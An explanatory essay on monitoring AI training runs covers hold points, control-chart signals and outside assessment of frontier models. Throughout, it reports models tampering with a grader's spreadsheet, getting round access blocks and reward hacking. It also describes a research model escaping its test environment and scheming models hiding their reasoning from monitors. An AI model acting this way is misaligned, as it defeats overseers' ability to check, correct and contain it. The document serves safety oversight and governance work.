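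Training continues between hold points unless a signal crosses its limit, but it continues past a hold point only if the evidence supports doing so. If a monitor breaks down halfway through a run, it raises no alarms and the dashboard looks normal, but the missing readings are a reason to wait at the next hold point.

### Where a run should stop

A developer needs at least three hold points: before reinforcement learning, before internal use and before release.

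Before reinforcement learning, reviewers should test the starting checkpoint thoroughly, because a trait monitor can miss a fault that is already present. They should also explain every open alarm from earlier stages, since the old limits stop applying when reinforcement learning begins. They should check the training tasks too, because a loophole in a grader is easiest to close before the model has learned to use it. Anthropic ran such a check for Claude Mythos Preview and fixed numerous problems, but it missed some flawed tasks and trained the model on them. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the monitors for reinforcement learning can detect known kinds of cheating.

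Putting a model into internal use is a deployment decision, even though no customer has access yet. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model used internally can also damage later models. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, and in its risk assessment it considers whether a model in that position could plant backdoors in code or poison its successors' training data.

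Before release, reviewers can draw on what happened during internal use. They should also look at any monitoring results the developers have kept unopened, and at the record of failed snapshots and abandoned fixes. Some users will try to misuse the model, and if the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back.

Reviewers at a hold point can approve the model, refuse it, ask for another week of tests, give it fewer permissions, limit the number of users or send the run back to an earlier checkpoint. They may need far more evidence to approve a model that can change the company's code than to approve one that can only read files.

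### An illustrative plan for one run

The plan below is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested this combination of signals. It assumes a mixture-of-experts model that goes through pretraining, a short finetuning stage and 40 days of reinforcement learning, with two checkpoints a day in the last stage.

Each alarm leads to one of four actions:

- **Log:** a program records the event and training continues.
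- **Evaluate:** people investigate within a day while training continues.
- **Pause:** a program stops the run until a named person restarts it.
- **Return:** the team discards recent work and restarts from an earlier checkpoint.

| Signal | Fault | How often read | Baseline | Chart | Alarm class | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of weights that should match | Software bug | Every step | Exact equality | None: any mismatch counts | High | Pause, then return to the last matching checkpoint |
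| Jump in weight updates | Chip returning wrong numbers | Every step | Warm-up phase | Fixed threshold | Event, not an alarm | Log and repeat the step |
| Stable rank of recent attention updates | Rounding errors | Every 500 steps | Small proxy runs | EWMA | Medium | Evaluate by repeating a stretch at higher precision |
| Router entropy | Overuse of a few experts | Every 500 steps | Small proxy runs | Shewhart | Low | Log, then evaluate if it persists |
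| Thirty named signals together | A change nobody named | Every checkpoint | Healthy readings from the same stage | T² and Q | Low, rising if it persists | Evaluate |
| Seven trait directions | Harmful disposition | Every 10 steps of finetuning, then every checkpoint | Varied harmless runs and known bad ones | Multivariate EWMA and a calibrated regressor | Medium | Evaluate with graded questions |
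| Reward-hacking probe on saved episodes | Learned cheating | Every checkpoint in reinforcement learning | Labelled honest and dishonest episodes | Fixed threshold | Medium | Evaluate |
| New episodes that learned features flag, by task type | New ways to cheat | Every checkpoint in reinforcement learning | Calibration episodes of the same type | EWMA of the count | Medium | Evaluate, then return if the habit has spread |
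| Share of detected hacks that the written reasoning omits | Reasoning that no longer reveals cheating | Every checkpoint in reinforcement learning | Start of reinforcement learning | EWMA | High | Pause and check what the reward code can read |
| Unplanned interventions | Fault hidden by repeated fixes | Weekly | Earlier runs | Shewhart chart of counts | Medium | Evaluate the log for a common cause |

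The actions are more drastic when the meaning of the signal is clearer. Mismatched copies of a weight are always an error, so a program can stop training without human approval. A high Q value may be harmless, so people investigate it before acting.

The workload from false alarms should be manageable. During reinforcement learning, five of the signals (from the thirty named signals to the omitted hacks) can each raise an alarm at any of 80 checkpoints over 40 days. If each signal gives one false alarm per 100 readings, the team should expect about four, which would take one person two days to investigate at half a day each. The number could be a good deal higher if the baseline is too narrow, as it has been in several published tests.

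### One alarm and the decision it leads to

Suppose the features flag about 100 of every 10,000 episodes of office work when the model is healthy, with a standard deviation of 10. At checkpoints 41 to 45, the counts are 104, 109, 113, 118 and 122. None exceeds the Shewhart limit of 130. But an EWMA with λ = 0.2 that was at zero before checkpoint 41 reaches 1.02 standard deviations at checkpoint 45, which is just over its limit of 0.98, and raises an alarm.

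The engineer on duty first confirms that the mix of office tasks hasn't changed and that the hardware and software checks show no problems. The new checkpoint's readings on saved episodes are normal, but the early checkpoint's readings are higher on the new episodes than on older ones. The difference therefore comes mainly from what the model now writes.

Next, reviewers read a random sample of 60 of the 122 flagged episodes. About 100 would have been flagged anyway, so they expect roughly 11 of the 60 to show something new. They find 12, all from the same faulty task, in which the model altered a spreadsheet that the grader uses to check the model's work. They then search older episodes and find that this behavior first appears at checkpoint 41.

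The team could repair the task and carry on, but that may not be enough if the model has learned a broader habit rather than one trick. The investigation takes two days, and by then the run has reached checkpoint 49. The team tests checkpoints 40 and 49 on the same 2,000 tasks, in which the model's access to a file is blocked. None of these tasks has a faulty grader. Checkpoint 40 gets round the block in 2 tasks and checkpoint 49 in 14. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about four, so a difference of 12 suggests that the habit has spread.

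The person in charge of the run orders the team to return to checkpoint 40, which discards four and a half days of training. The team repairs the task and trains again. At the new checkpoint 49, the model bypasses the block in 3 cases out of 2,000.

Reviewers then consider the evidence at the hold point before internal use. Three cases in 2,000 is a rate of 0.15%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.44%. If staff gave the model 10,000 similar tasks a day, it would get around a block between 3 and 44 times. The reviewers accept this rate for a model with read-only access to shared systems, but not for one that can change them. They allow internal use with read-only access and ask for a new test before anyone widens the permissions.

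The chart only showed people when to look and which episodes to read. It did this about four days before the run would have become much more expensive to repair, if the habit had kept spreading at the same pace. The decision depended on a behavioural test, an estimate of how heavily staff would use the model, and a judgement about how much damage each case could do.

### What happened with Claude Mythos Preview

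Mythos Preview showed signs of very strong abilities early in training. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, which was the right point for a hold. Anthropic had never done this for an earlier model. The model passed, and staff got access to a first version on 24 February 2026.

Early versions of an Anthropic model occasionally took reckless actions to get round obstacles during internal use. The most worrying cases came from complex internal tasks rather than the company's evaluations. Anthropic's monitors had seen loosely similar reward hacking in training, including attempts to gain more access inside the test environment after being blocked, but nobody could tell how this would carry over to real work. In its later risk assessment, Anthropic quoted its own admission that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model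 internally.

Rare behaviour is hard to find in a one-day review. If a model does something reckless once in 20,000 tasks, there is about a 10% chance that the behaviour will appear in a review of 2,000 realistic tasks. At a company whose staff give the model 10,000 tasks a day, it will occur every two days on average.

The illustrative plan would have repeated much of what Anthropic already did, since it checked the tasks, monitored the episodes and reviewed the model before internal use. A multivariate chart could have added evidence about whether bad behaviour was spreading beyond the training tasks. Anthropic thinks the reckless behaviour was mainly an accidental generalisation that it wouldn't expect to see directly in training episodes. Readings from fixed prompts measure the model rather than its training episodes, so they might have moved even if most episodes looked harmless. If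 readings for harmlessness and willingness to accept correction had drifted while the monitors were finding more hacks, reviewers would have had a reason to extend the 24-hour review, or to test the model on tasks with blocked access before giving it wide permissions.

That is only a possibility, because the seven-trait monitor comes from short finetuning runs on much smaller models, and nobody has published a test of it during frontier reinforcement learning. The baseline would also have been weak, because Mythos Preview was a larger step up from its predecessor than earlier releases had been from theirs. An engineer comparing its training run with that of Claude Opus 4.6 would have seen many differences and could have attributed most of them to greater ability. An average over fixed prompts might also have missed a behaviour that appears only in rare, complicated situations.

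A chart of dispositions also leaves out how much harm a model can do. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to then by essentially every available measure, but rated its overall risk higher than that of previous models because it was more capable and worked with more autonomy. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much damage each time, the chart could improve even though the expected damage is two and a half times as high. Reviewers therefore need a separate estimate of what the model can do with the permissions they are about to give it.

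The release decision, made six weeks after internal use began, also depended on the model's abilities. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of partners for defensive security work and withheld the model from general use, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company says its own scaling policy didn't require this restriction.

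OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into new evaluations. Improvement on these evaluations led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. An initial period of internal use with few permissions and close monitoring is therefore a valuable test, provided that the developer is prepared to withdraw the model.

### Outside assessment of the training run

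At all these hold points, the developer judges its own evidence. In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued that outsiders should assess training runs as well as finished models. Apollo intends to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal being adopted.

Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend and deliberately hides its intentions or abilities from them. A scheming model would escape the final tests only if it chose well when to misbehave and if people couldn't follow its reasoning. Apollo argues that both conditions are less likely to hold midway through training than at the end:

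1. The likeliest source of scheming is reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model with a goal of its own might behave well during training for strategic reasons, and training would then reward the strategy.
2. At first the strategy is difficult, so the model has to write out some of its reasoning. It also makes mistakes about when people are watching.
3. Further training punishes the visible mistakes, which leaves a more cautious model.
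4. The written evidence fades as well. Penalties on length discourage the model from spelling out a familiar strategy, training for a pleasant style changes how it phrases its thoughts, and developers may train away alarming passages when they find them.

Apollo estimates, though it is very uncertain, a chance of more than about 50% that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect at the end. Some indirect evidence supports this. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have reasoned about their graders during training, and they appear to do so more as training goes on. In Apollo's own tests, GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, plausibly because it recognised the tests so easily that it had no need to say so. But this result compares two models rather than two checkpoints of one run, and nobody has yet observed a schemer developing in ordinary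 training.

The argument depends most on the claim that early scheming is clumsy. If a model could already scheme well after pretraining, an intermediate checkpoint would reveal little more than the final one. Apollo accepts this but considers it unlikely, because predicting text gives a model much less reason to pursue goals. Testing intermediate checkpoints is worthwhile even if the claim is more likely false than true, because developers already save them and testing a few takes little compute compared with the training run.

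The proposal covers three kinds of assessment, which require different skills and access. In checkpoint tests, outsiders examine intermediate versions of the model or send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run. They need to see the model's unedited reasoning but not its training data. In data inspection, they examine the finetuning examples, the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts at those tasks. If a checkpoint games an evaluation, inspectors need these records to tell whether the developer rewarded it for doing the same in training. They might also find a planted fault, such as a secret loyalty to one customer, that would be very hard to trigger in the finished model. In a process review, the developer shares a record of what it noticed during the run and how it responded, so that outsiders can judge how far its fixes have selected for models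 that don't trigger the monitor.

Secrecy is the largest obstacle to giving outside assessors access. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so assessors could work on the developer's own machines with strict limits on what they copy out. But an important detail of the training method may fit into one sentence, and once an assessor knows it, only a confidentiality agreement protects it. Apollo also describes a circular problem in which developers won't give deep access to people without proven methods, and outsiders can't develop the methods without access. Even with full access, assessors have no model confirmed to be scheming on which to test their methods, and nobody knows how many rounds of correction are too many.

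One of Apollo's suggestions for getting started is for the developer and the assessor to pick two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and to share only the training data from between them. A control chart of internal signals could help find such pairs. In the worked example, the assessor would receive only the data between checkpoints 40 and 45.

Apollo expects these assessments to cause little delay because they can run alongside training. It also suggests that early ones don't need to follow the release schedule. That makes sense while people are still developing the methods, but an assessment finished after a release can't inform the decision to release.

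OpenAI began a pilot of embedded assessments in November 2026 with four organisations, including Apollo. The pilot's protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They address some of the problems of secrecy and independence, but don't settle whether the assessors can delay a training run. Without that power, the assessors could only advise the people who have it.

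### What companies and regulators require during training

OpenAI tightened its rules after July 2026, when a research model escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of internal activations for models at least as capable as Sol. In every reinforcement learning run or evaluation that involves tools, activation classifiers must inspect the model at every token it produces. These classifiers are the first stage of a layered system. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

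If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As with a hold point, the burden of proof is on continuing.

An incident on 20 September shows why the deadline matters. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in a training task exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since described a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This shortens the time between a decision and its effect, but the team still has to decide whether to give the instruction.

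OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. In August it had already reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold then. So a major developer will stop expensive training on evidence from a monitor, at least when the evidence is a clear breach of containment, such as a model reaching the internet. It's harder to predict how the company would respond to a T² value that has been slightly too high for three days.

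OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, comes closest to a hold point inside a run. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers then decide, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

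OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet, monitors everything its frontier research models do and assesses how easily they can be monitored. Before internal use, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. These reviews match two of the three hold points in the illustrative plan. The third, for reinforcement learning, comes from the September guidelines.

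OpenAI's activation classifiers look for dangerous actions in progress, such as unauthorised access or data theft. They don't track whether a model's dispositions drift between checkpoints. The company could probably chart the classifiers' output across a run, after correcting for changes in the tasks, but its published rules don't require this.

An older rule is based on a model's abilities rather than its behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have reached this level in cybersecurity, and it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

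Anthropic's formal duties, as it described them for Mythos Preview, mainly concern reports and releases. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those covered in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Neither duty requires a run to stop at a particular stage or involves an internal signal. In practice, the company does considerably more, including the feature pipeline and the 24-hour review, but it could drop these practices more easily than a published commitment.

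The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models, asks companies to set trigger points in advance and run lighter evaluations when a model reaches them. They can define these points by training compute, stage of development or time, among other things. A trigger point is weaker than a hold point because training can continue while the evaluation runs. Companies must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the EU market, and they commit to continuing development only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code doesn't prescribe probes, trait directions or any other internal signal, so a company could include them in its evaluations or comply with behavioural tests alone.

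OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the AI Act covers, and its coverage depends on legal thresholds for training compute. The Preparedness Framework has no such thresholds, so it could cover a smaller model with a dangerous capability that the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to work with developers on voluntary best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.
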